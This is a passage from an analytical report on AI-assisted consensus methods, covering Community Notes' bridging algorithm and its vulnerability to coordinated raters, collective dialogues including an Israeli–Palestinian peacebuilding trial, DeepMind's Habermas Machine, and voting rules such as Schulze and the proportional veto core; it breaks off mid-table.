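Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people, giving each person and each note two leanings. To test whether the second leaning was real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a later, smaller dataset and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 0.377 without leanings, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three.

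They interpret the first leaning as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine were the most extreme on it. Nobody measured the raters' trust, so this interpretation rests on the notes' topics. The second leaning might instead have reflected which subjects people rate. To rule that out, they learned people's positions from eight other topics and predicted how the same people would rate notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. Adding the second leaning improved those predictions more than adding the first had. This is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement, but it does not confirm that it is about trust.

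Whether X publishes a note is closely related to how much the note divides people on the second leaning. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second leaning and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

The model with two leanings also gave low helpfulness to these notes that bridge the political divide, so they would still fail under the present rule. Some of them may simply be less helpful, so X is not necessarily wrong to hold them back. To use two leanings, X would have to decide which divides a note must cross, and that choice can change the result, as splitting group A did in the town. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Selvam and colleagues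 warn that with more dimensions, the software might reward notes for bridging differences in taste, such as tone or humour.

The method also finds the most agreement on the least divisive topics. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27% of notes about scams, but only 7% of those about immigration and 6% about Israel and Gaza. These rates come from the fifth of notes that the researchers could assign to a topic by keywords, most of them in English. Still, a group seeking common ground on its most divisive question should expect few statements to pass.

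### Biased raters and coordinated rating

People choose which notes to write and rate, and their choices are biased. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes leaned the same way as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Researchers cannot easily tell how much this bias distorts the results, because nobody has an independent measure of how helpful each real note is.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this problem by simulating the notes. They assigned each of the 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a leaning, created 10,750 simulated raters, and matched the number and mix of ratings to X's data. They then ran X's published code to see which notes it would select.

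In an easier test, where every rater rated all 2,000 notes, the software missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it usually missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest. It missed more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Errors became more common when people mostly rated notes from their own side and less common when they mostly rated notes from the other side. An organiser could therefore ask participants to rate statements from people they usually disagree with.

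A coordinated group of dishonest raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes with one leaning, while notes with the opposite leaning appeared as usual. The group needed to make up 5% to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. X's code removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final outcomes. This worked against small numbers of dishonest raters but failed once there were enough of them to change the outcomes.

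The percentages depend on how Truong and colleagues assumed people behave, and real raters may be better or worse. But the simulation used the model's own assumptions, including that people disagree along a single dimension, so it should have been a fairly easy test.

People do try to coordinate ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful" after it reached "helpful" status. The note lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. Journalism researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second one.

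Coordination can promote notes as well as suppress them. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found that a small coordinated group could create a false appearance of broad agreement for up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower-scoring half. That figure applies to the core model alone, and X has added several safeguards to it:

- X looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar ratings and can ignore those ratings.
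- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it has to collect more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line.
- X asks a sample of contributors to rate notes, and recalculates the score from those ratings alone. If the result is too different from the ordinary score, the note does not appear. X introduced this check as part of the research.

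The last safeguard is especially useful because a group trying to promote a note cannot choose who is in the sample, so it would need many more accounts to have the same influence. Other defences, such as stricter identity checks or a higher threshold, would keep out some honest contributors or delay good notes further.

### From statements to a policy

Community Notes makes a separate decision about each note. A collective dialogue uses similar rankings to build a longer text. Participants answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers, and the organisers turn the answers with broad support into a policy. In their three US trials on rules for AI assistants, Konya and colleagues followed these steps:

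1. Between 250 and 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, answered questions about it and voted on other people's answers. Remesh predicted the votes that they did not cast.
2. Software selected the answers that did best on the lowest-rate test across demographic groups.
3. The language model GPT-4 summarised the ideas in those answers and drafted policy clauses. For each clause, the software also found the most closely related answer and estimated how well it justified the clause. The organisers then chose which clauses to keep.
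4. Experts pointed out gaps and unclear wording, and the organisers revised the draft.
5. A second sample of 250 to 300 people commented on the new version and gave reasons for and against it. The organisers revised it again.
6. A sample of 1,000 people read the final policy along with those reasons, and voted on each clause and on the whole.

Each trial collected about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, and cost around $10,000. Each clause links to an answer, so readers can check where the clause came from. The final vote tests whether people still support the text after the language model, the experts and the organisers have all changed it. The organisers still have a lot of influence, because they write the briefing, choose the experts and decide which suggestions to adopt.

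The lowest-rate test can favour cautious answers over informative ones. In one set of results from the vaccine trial, two answers each had 55% predicted agreement overall. One would have the AI give people all the available information and refer them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The other would have it avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. Across groups defined by age, religion and gender, the lowest rate was 46% for the first answer and 51% for the second, so the test would rank the second higher.

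The finished medical policy had a similar pattern. The clause requiring the AI to say it isn't a doctor had 81% support, and one encouraging a healthy lifestyle had 80%. A clause ranking medical sources by trustworthiness had 64%, although it gave developers much clearer instructions. If no answer has support across the groups, the process can't produce a clause, even when somebody has to make a decision. Konya and colleagues suggest that a simple count of approvals could settle such cases.

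### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The participants in the US trials were strangers to one another with little at stake. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a version of the process carried out during a war. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, from April to July 2024. The participants were Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organisers treated the last as a separate group because its members might not identify fully with either of the others.

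The groups first held separate dialogues, with about 100 people in total, to build enough trust for a joint one. The organisers asked people which "red lines" they would not cross themselves and which they would not accept the other side crossing. Some answers matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not engage in talk of deporting Palestinians.

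One red line for Israeli Jews was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people reviewing the results worried that this would prevent anyone from explaining why it happened. The reviewers agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, which would cross the line, while explaining it meant describing its causes, which would not. Ranking the original statements would not have produced this distinction, because it came from people discussing what the words meant.

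About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, writing and voting in Hebrew, Arabic or English with machine translation. To find answers that bridged the groups, Konya and colleagues applied the lowest-rate test across demographic groups. One faulty prediction could make a good answer fail this test, so they also fitted the Community Notes model to the votes and selected answers with high general agreement and little leaning. An answer could go forward by passing either test.

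A language model combined the selected answers into short statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. This took a few hours, while negotiating such a text can take months. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of every side reviewed the statements before the final vote. The vote involved no predictions by software.

The process produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. The demand for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" ranked first, with at least 92% agreement in each of the three groups. Participants voted on both parts together, so the result does not show how many would have supported either part alone.

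There were also five messages to people in the region. For both the messages and the demands, participants ranked the statements and said whether they agreed with them. In the priority score below, a statement gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. These points are averaged so that the three groups count equally.

| Message to people in the region | Lowest agreement in any group | Priority score |
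|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The message about occupation had the least agreement of the five but nearly the highest priority. The message about a regional coalition had 92% agreement in its least favourable group, but few people thought it was the most important. Organisers who look only at agreement may therefore publish widely accepted statements that few people consider a priority.

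All the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of opinion among Israelis or Palestinians in general. People who work for peace probably agreed on a good deal beforehand, and the process may have revealed that agreement more than it created it. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effects of the ranking, the language model and the earlier dialogues. Konya and colleagues also published only selected results, and gave no separate figures for each side, to avoid inflaming the conflict. Readers therefore cannot tell how many proposals failed or which group was least satisfied.

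The sample was better suited to the Alliance's purposes. The Alliance wanted a joint letter and public messages that its own members could support, at a time when many of them doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. The final vote is good evidence that the members who took part could support the letter and messages.

Konya and colleagues warn that ranking statements by agreement tends to favour bland or abstract ones, which may be of little use in a peace agreement. The Polis data on ambiguous wording do not remove this concern, because a statement can be clear and still require very little of anyone. Konya and colleagues suggest combining the bridging score with a measure of how concrete each statement is.

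Ranking also misses packages whose parts are unpopular on their own, unless someone has already proposed the whole package. In the town, drivers might reject any closure by itself and cyclists might reject any new car park by itself, but both might accept a weekend closure together with a small car park at the edge of the centre.

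## Writing a new statement for the group to endorse

When nobody has proposed a package that both sides could accept, a mediator can write one. Human mediators often meet privately with each side and then present a single text to everyone. Since 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models to do something similar for small groups.

### Training a model to write for approval

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Small groups of people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted statements from those opinions, and participants rated each draft's quality and how much they agreed with it. The researchers trained Chinchilla further on the drafts with high quality ratings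 and used the agreement ratings to train a reward model.

For each new group, the model wrote 16 drafts and software kept the one with the highest predicted approval. This requires a rule for combining several people's approval into one number, which economists call a welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted approvals of the n members, and α sets how much inequality between them counts against a draft. With α at 0, W is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, W approaches the nth root of the product of the approvals, and as α becomes very large, it approaches the lowest approval in the group. Suppose three residents of the town would rate one draft 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and another draft 5, 4 and 4. The first draft has the higher average (4.67 to 4.33), but the second has the higher cube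 root of the product (4.31 to 4.16) and the higher minimum (4 to 2).

The researchers compared these rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in the average rating or the rating of the least satisfied member. They suggest that statements chosen by the average already took account of both majority and minority views. Alternatively, the 16 drafts may have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter.

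Participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of the original Chinchilla, which had only a prompt to work from, more than 70% of the time. In 41% of the rounds where members began on different sides, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member in 65% of cases. This comparison favoured the model, because the other members were giving their own views and not writing for the group.

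Bakker and colleagues tested whether their model scored well by using members' opinions or just by writing pleasant text that suits anyone. They left some members' opinions out of the drafting without telling them. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The model was therefore using what people had written.

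### An example about speed limits

Bakker and colleagues published one example that they had picked at random from statements on divisive questions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the model had three opinions to work with:

- The first person thought the higher limits were fine, but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced.
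- The second wanted lower limits because they would cut pollution, fuel use and deaths.
- The third thought the limits were mainly fine, and liked the reduced limits around schools and parks in their area.

The model wrote that "speed limits are currently appropriate", that enforcement should be stricter near schools and in other places with many pedestrians, and that people needed more education about how speeding affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

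Everyone gets something from this text. But it uses the second person's reasons for lower limits to argue for education, so anyone who shares that person's view would be endorsing a statement that rejects their answer. The text also seems to leave out some common ground. Two of the three people wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and the third approved of them near schools. If the members could have objected to the draft, one of them might have pointed this out.

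### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave people that opportunity in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their Habermas Machine also uses predicted rankings instead of predicted ratings. Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that people might gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft.

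A group usually has five members and discusses three questions in about an hour. The members first rate how much they agree with a position on each question, such as lowering the voting age to 16, and then spend about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
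3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. Software uses the predicted rankings to hold a mock election and keeps the winner. The machine repeats the drafting and the election to produce several winners, typically four.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winning draft.
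7. The machine writes and selects new drafts using the opinions, the winning draft and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
8. Each person chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revised draft.

After the last question, everyone rates the original positions again.

The machine writes 64 drafts and uses mock elections to choose four to offer the group, so people don't have to read the other 60. All the elections use the Schulze rule, which picks the draft that beats every other draft head to head, if such a draft exists. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that this rule lets a slight majority override a minority.

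The reward model learned from rankings that earlier participants had given. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. The chance that a person prefers draft A to draft B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% with a one-point lead. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit people's actual choices. According to the 2026 paper, the mock election raised people's endorsement of the statements more than any other part of the system.

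The machine's drafts can also include proposals that no participant has mentioned. In a published session on compulsory voting, the winning first draft mainly opposed compulsion but included one such proposal, that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout. The drafts that followed the critiques changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who do not vote.

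### Comparison with human mediators

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The other members then compared a statement from the human mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

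The mediators were ordinary participants with some training in writing group statements, and they could earn a bonus if the group preferred theirs. The experiment had no critique round for them, so they could not revise a draft after hearing objections, which is a large part of a mediator's job. Each had several minutes to write one statement, while the machine could choose among many drafts using a reward model trained on thousands of rankings. The experiment therefore shows that a specially trained system writes somewhat better first drafts than a layperson does. It did not compare the system with an experienced mediator who could talk to the participants.

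Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view than the human ones. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The closest support for this is that the raters thought the human statements more likely to express the writer's own opinion.

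Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine is attractive mainly because it is fast, gives each participant's predicted vote equal weight, and might work for groups too large for a human mediator, rather than because it is better than people. In their 2026 paper, they also suggest that a human facilitator could use it to draft statements and then edit them before the group sees them.

### What the critiques add

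In three further sets of groups, totaling 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have done so merely because it came later, or because they had worked on it and wanted their effort to have been worthwhile.

Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Effort alone cannot explain this preference, because everyone had made the same effort. This is probably the best-controlled result in the paper, and it suggests that organisers should let people object to a draft before asking them to endorse it.

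### Whether people changed their minds

People can endorse a statement and still disagree about the policy. The ratings of the original positions are better evidence of agreement on policy, since they measure views on the issue rather than on the machine's text. Tessler and colleagues measured this agreement by taking the share of a group on one side of a position and subtracting the share on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

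This score rose by an average of about eight points in the three sets of groups. If one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. That is a real shift for 15 minutes of work on each question, but most groups remained divided.

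For comparison, 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their average score did not change. This suggests that reading other people's views is not enough, but these participants also wrote no critiques, so they may have thought less about the issue. They also couldn't reply to one another, so the result does not show that the machine works better than live discussions like those in Dallas, where Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many proposals without any joint text.

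The effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Those rounds had no critiques, so writing critiques is less likely to explain the convergence elsewhere. However, the human mediators did best in those rounds, so the rounds may not be typical.

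### The weight of minority views

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "no, I disagree" and those for "yes, I agree", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would best explain where the group statements fell.

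Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The critiques raised that weight to 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority's opinions are at +1 on a line and the minority's are at −1, a first statement would be at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. A revised one would be at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side of the midpoint.

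Participants' own views, however, moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A person in the minority might see their concerns in the text, feel the group had heard them, and accept the majority's position. That could be a fair outcome or a subtle form of pressure, and the numbers are compatible with both. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

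The measure is rough. It reduces each text to a point between yes and no, and the positions of people's written opinions explained only 41% of the variation in their ratings. A statement could have the right position on this line and still omit the one condition that a minority cared about. The weights are averages, so, as Chooi and colleagues note, they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group.

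### A representative assembly

Most of the earlier participants came from a crowdsourcing website. To test the machine on a group more typical of the public, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits citizens' assemblies. The foundation selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups.

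Endorsement levels were similar to those in the earlier groups, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction, which it did on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
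| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three is weaker than for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

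If the language model had a political slant, it might have moved everyone in the same direction. The researchers therefore checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their members' opinions moved further towards agreement. They found no significant relationship, which makes a crude slant less likely, but the check would not detect a slant in the choice of arguments rather than in the overall position. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, so some of the movement may have come from members thinking about the issues.

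Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts. The machine doesn't check facts, so a mistaken belief shared by participants may end up in the group statement. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed giving an AI system balanced background material so that participants could ask it questions before writing their opinions. They warn that this would also make it possible to lead people to a predetermined conclusion.

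### What an endorsement means

In surveys after each round, participants said in about 60% of cases that their view had not changed, and in 67% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Participants must therefore have said both in at least a quarter of all cases. It seems that some people found their existing view better expressed in the machine-written statement than in their own, or were happy to accept the points it added.

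An endorsement can therefore mean several things. The machine could give the town this statement: "We want a street where children can walk safely and shops can make a living, and we disagree about whether a weekend closure would achieve that." Everyone could endorse it, including residents who would vote on opposite sides. If the council then announced that the residents had reached agreement, it would mislead people about the policy, even though the endorsed statement was accurate.

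Tessler and colleagues accept much of this. In 2024 they wrote that people might endorse a statement because the process was fair, not because the statement fully matched their views. Their 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. By this definition, a statement that sets out exactly where a group disagrees is a success, because the group then knows what to vote on or negotiate next. They also say that the machine's statements should be proposals, not binding policies. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the headline results more modest, since a high endorsement rate could mean that people agree on a policy or only that they agree on how to describe the dispute.

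Other critics question the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus, so a machine named after him that optimises for consensus may work against his ideal. The same paper reports a more political objection from Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

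### Larger groups and higher stakes

The strongest argument for an automated mediator is that it could serve groups far too large for a human one, but the experiments only tested groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that human mediators are competitive at that size. They also warn that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that a text based on 1,000 opinions would be hard to check for views the model had invented.

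They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect all 111 statements and see where a point was added or dropped. But the layers could also filter out minority views. If two people at every table held the same view and each table's statement left it out, the view of 200 residents would be missing before the second stage began.

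The mock elections also depend on the reward model being equally accurate for everyone. It may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, or having the system ask a question when a prediction is uncertain. In a large group, this would take up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

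People may also misrepresent their opinions when a real decision is at stake. A shopkeeper who would accept a weekend closure might write that any closure would be ruinous, hoping to make the draft favour keeping the street open. The Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and the 2026 paper says that participants might learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly.

### Prompted models

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and organisers today would more likely prompt a general-purpose model than train their own. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found that their small trained reward model predicted people's preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they had only prompted. That was evidence for special training, but much stronger models have appeared since.

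One advantage of a prompt is that people can read and change it. *Habermolt*, a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, instructs each agent to rank statements by how well they match its user's values, and to rank vague ones low. A trained reward model, by contrast, learns whatever its raters preferred, which may include length or polish.

Chooi and colleagues tested prompted models on simulated voters. The common-ground statements the models wrote were generally hard for any sizeable bloc to object to, but they were much worse when the model was poorly matched to the population it was writing for.

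Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, rebuilt the Habermas Machine with small prompted models and compared it with other methods. To represent each participant, they gave a language model that person's opinion and measured the perplexity of the group statement, which is how unexpected the text is given that opinion. A perplexity of 8 means that the model typically gives each successive piece of text a probability of one in eight. The statement's score is the highest perplexity for any member, so a low score means that the text is predictable even for the least satisfied member's model. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the statements on behalf of each member, and recorded the worst rank each method received.

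| Method | Highest perplexity (lower is better) | Worst rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Beam search | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Habermas Machine with 5 drafts | 17.1 | 5.4 |
| Lookahead search | 8.0 | 5.8 |

The "best of" methods generate several drafts and keep the one with the lowest score. The two search methods build a statement piece by piece, aiming for text that suits the least satisfied member. Beam search keeps several partial statements at once, while lookahead search tests possible continuations a few pieces ahead before choosing the next piece.

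The prompted Habermas Machine did badly on perplexity, but all the other methods used perplexity to choose their text, so the first column favours them. The two measures also gave different results, with lookahead search far ahead of the Habermas Machine on perplexity but ranked last by GPT-4.1. Blair and Larson compared a similar measure with ratings from 42 people and found the correlation "still somewhat low".

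Writing more drafts didn't help the prompted Habermas Machine either. Its perplexity was about 15.5 whether it wrote one draft or 50, so its mock election added nothing on this measure. In the 2024 experiments with people, the election had been the most valuable part of the system. The prompted models may have been worse at predicting rankings, or the Schulze rule may not favour the drafts that suit the least satisfied member. Asking real groups to rank the drafts would help distinguish these explanations, but Blair and Larson's comparison used models as judges.

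## Choosing among statements without overriding minorities

A mediator that has written 16 drafts needs a rule for choosing one. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, a ranked voting method from 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), written by the rule's inventor, reports that more than 200 organisations use it, including the Debian software project and the Pirate Party of Sweden. One of the rule's properties suits machine-written text well, but the rule can also select the statement that a minority likes least.

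### Chains of majorities

If one draft beats every other in head-to-head votes, the Schulze rule picks it. Sometimes the majorities form a cycle instead, as they did when the nine-member committee ranked three plans for the main street before its discussion.

The rule settles this by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its weakest victory, and the table lists this number after each chain.

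| Comparison | Strongest chain for the first plan | Strongest chain for the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open or weekends | open beats weekends: 6 | weekends beats daily, daily beats open: 5 |
| Weekends or daily | weekends beats daily: 7 | daily beats open, open beats weekends: 5 |
| Open or daily | open beats weekends, weekends beats daily: 6 | daily beats open: 5 |

Keeping the street open wins because it has the stronger chain against each of the other plans. In a three-way cycle like this one, applying the rule amounts to discarding the narrowest majority, here the five-to-four vote for daily closure over an open street.

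The Schulze rule is clone-proof, which means that near-copies of an option do not split its vote. Suppose 60 residents favour weekend closure and 40 want the street open, and a language model writes two almost identical texts for weekend closure and one for an open street. If only first choices count, the 60 may split 30–30, and the open street wins with 40. The Schulze rule compares options head-to-head, so each weekend text still beats the open street by 60 to 40 and the extra copy makes no difference. This protection is useful because a language model asked for 16 drafts is likely to produce several close paraphrases. In *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), Pierczynski and Szufa name only one other well-established rule that is both clone-proof and monotone, meaning that ranking an option higher never harms it.

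### How a slight majority can impose a text

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that an option ranked first by more than half of the voters is always the only Schulze winner. Chooi and colleagues argue that this makes the rule a poor way to find common ground, and that clone-proofness can make things worse. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one text that insults a minority. Voters regard the 99 as interchangeable, so a clone-proof rule in effect treats them as a single option, and the insult wins if 51% of voters prefer it to the neutral text.

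The protection is also fragile because it applies only when every voter treats the copies alike. Two paraphrases that differ by one contentious adjective may not count as clones. Chooi and colleagues point to an election in which near-clones changed the Schulze result.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues prefer an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Take any set of people, called a coalition. The coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer some set of other options to it, and

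share of the options in that set > 1 − coalition's share of the people

The proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. Moulin showed that it always contains at least one option, according to *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026).

Suppose ten people rank five statements. Seven rank them E, A, B, C, D, and three rank them D, C, B, A, E. The Schulze rule elects E because a majority ranks it first. But a group can block a statement if the share of statements that all its members prefer to it is greater than one minus the group's share of the people. The three who rank E last all prefer the other four statements, so they block E, because 0.8 is greater than 0.7. Two people could not block it, because 0.8 is not greater than 0.8.

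The majority can block statements too. All seven prefer E and A to each of B, C and D. E and A are 0.4 of the options, which is more than 0.3, so the seven block B, C and D, and only A remains. The majority gets its second choice instead of its first and the minority gets its fourth instead of its last, which is modest protection and far from an even compromise.

Chooi and colleagues measure how badly an option fails by adding a number, ε, to the right-hand side of the test and finding the smallest value at which no coalition can block the option. For E, 0.8 > 0.7 + ε stops being true when ε reaches 0.1, so its "critical epsilon" is 0.1. For A, it is zero. The critical epsilon is roughly the share of the population that one would have to leave out of each blocking coalition for the option to pass.

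The veto core deals with two weaknesses of the group-based scores. In the town example, when software split five residents off from group B, those five could block the six-month trial under the lowest-rate test. Under the veto core, five people in 100 can block an option only if they all rank it below more than 95% of the alternatives. The core also protects coalitions that no software has identified, such as a dissenting 15% spread evenly across the opinion groups.

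The core is based on rankings, which leave out how much people care, so three people with a mild dislike can block something that seven badly need. An option can also be in the core without being acceptable to anyone, if the alternatives are worse. And protecting minorities can mean choosing an option further from the voters as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe, in *k-Approval Veto* (2025), describe a range of voting rules that make this tradeoff differently.

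### Striking out drafts

A language model can write an endless number of texts, so nobody can list all the options and count them. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the share of the options with a share of the model's output, meaning the chance that a new draft would belong to the preferred set. Their procedure for finding a good statement is simple:

1. The model writes a large number of drafts.
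2. Software picks a person at random, who strikes out their least favourite remaining draft.
3. Software keeps picking people at random, with repeats allowed, until one draft remains.

With the five statements above, the procedure takes four strikes. If it happens to pick three people from the majority and one from the minority, they strike out D, C, B and E, and A remains. But 24% of the time all four picks come from the majority, and E survives. A larger sample makes such accidents rare. To be sure of a critical epsilon of at most ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the formula for the number of drafts is

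(8 / ε²) × ln[ (32 / (ε²δ)) × ln(32 / (ε²δ)) ]

For an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 10,800 drafts. The formula does not include population size, so the number is the same for a town and a country. Chooi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of drafts that grows with 1/ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many.

Generating a good draft is much easier than identifying one. At least a tenth of the model's output meets the 0.1 standard, whatever people's preferences are. Thirty drafts will therefore include a good one more than 95% of the time, and even the Habermas Machine's 16 would include one at least 81% of the time. The larger sample is for identifying which draft is good.

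No participant will read 10,800 drafts, and finding every participant's least favourite by comparing two drafts at a time would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice a model would have to predict people's choices, and the guarantee would then apply to those predictions rather than to people's actual choices.

### Results with simulated voters

Much smaller samples may be enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, play 100 varied Americans. On each of six political topics, the model wrote one statement per person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winning statement's critical epsilon for the full 100.

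On abortion, a rule that always picks from the veto core of its sample averaged 0.001. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, averaged 0.008, and the Schulze rule 0.011. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, averaged 0.020. Counting only first places gave 0.087, worse than the 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The rules ranked in the same order on all six topics.

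The veto-based rule's lead is unsurprising because the rule targets what the researchers measured. The Schulze rule came close, which is more informative. Its average of 0.011 means that its winners were typically about one percentage point from the core, so the insulting text that wins by a slight majority seems to be rare, at least among these simulated voters. A few results could still be bad despite the low average, which is why Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group.

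They also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement, giving it different amounts of information. They then repeated the test with conservative voters only. The table gives the average critical epsilon on abortion, where the change was largest.

| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
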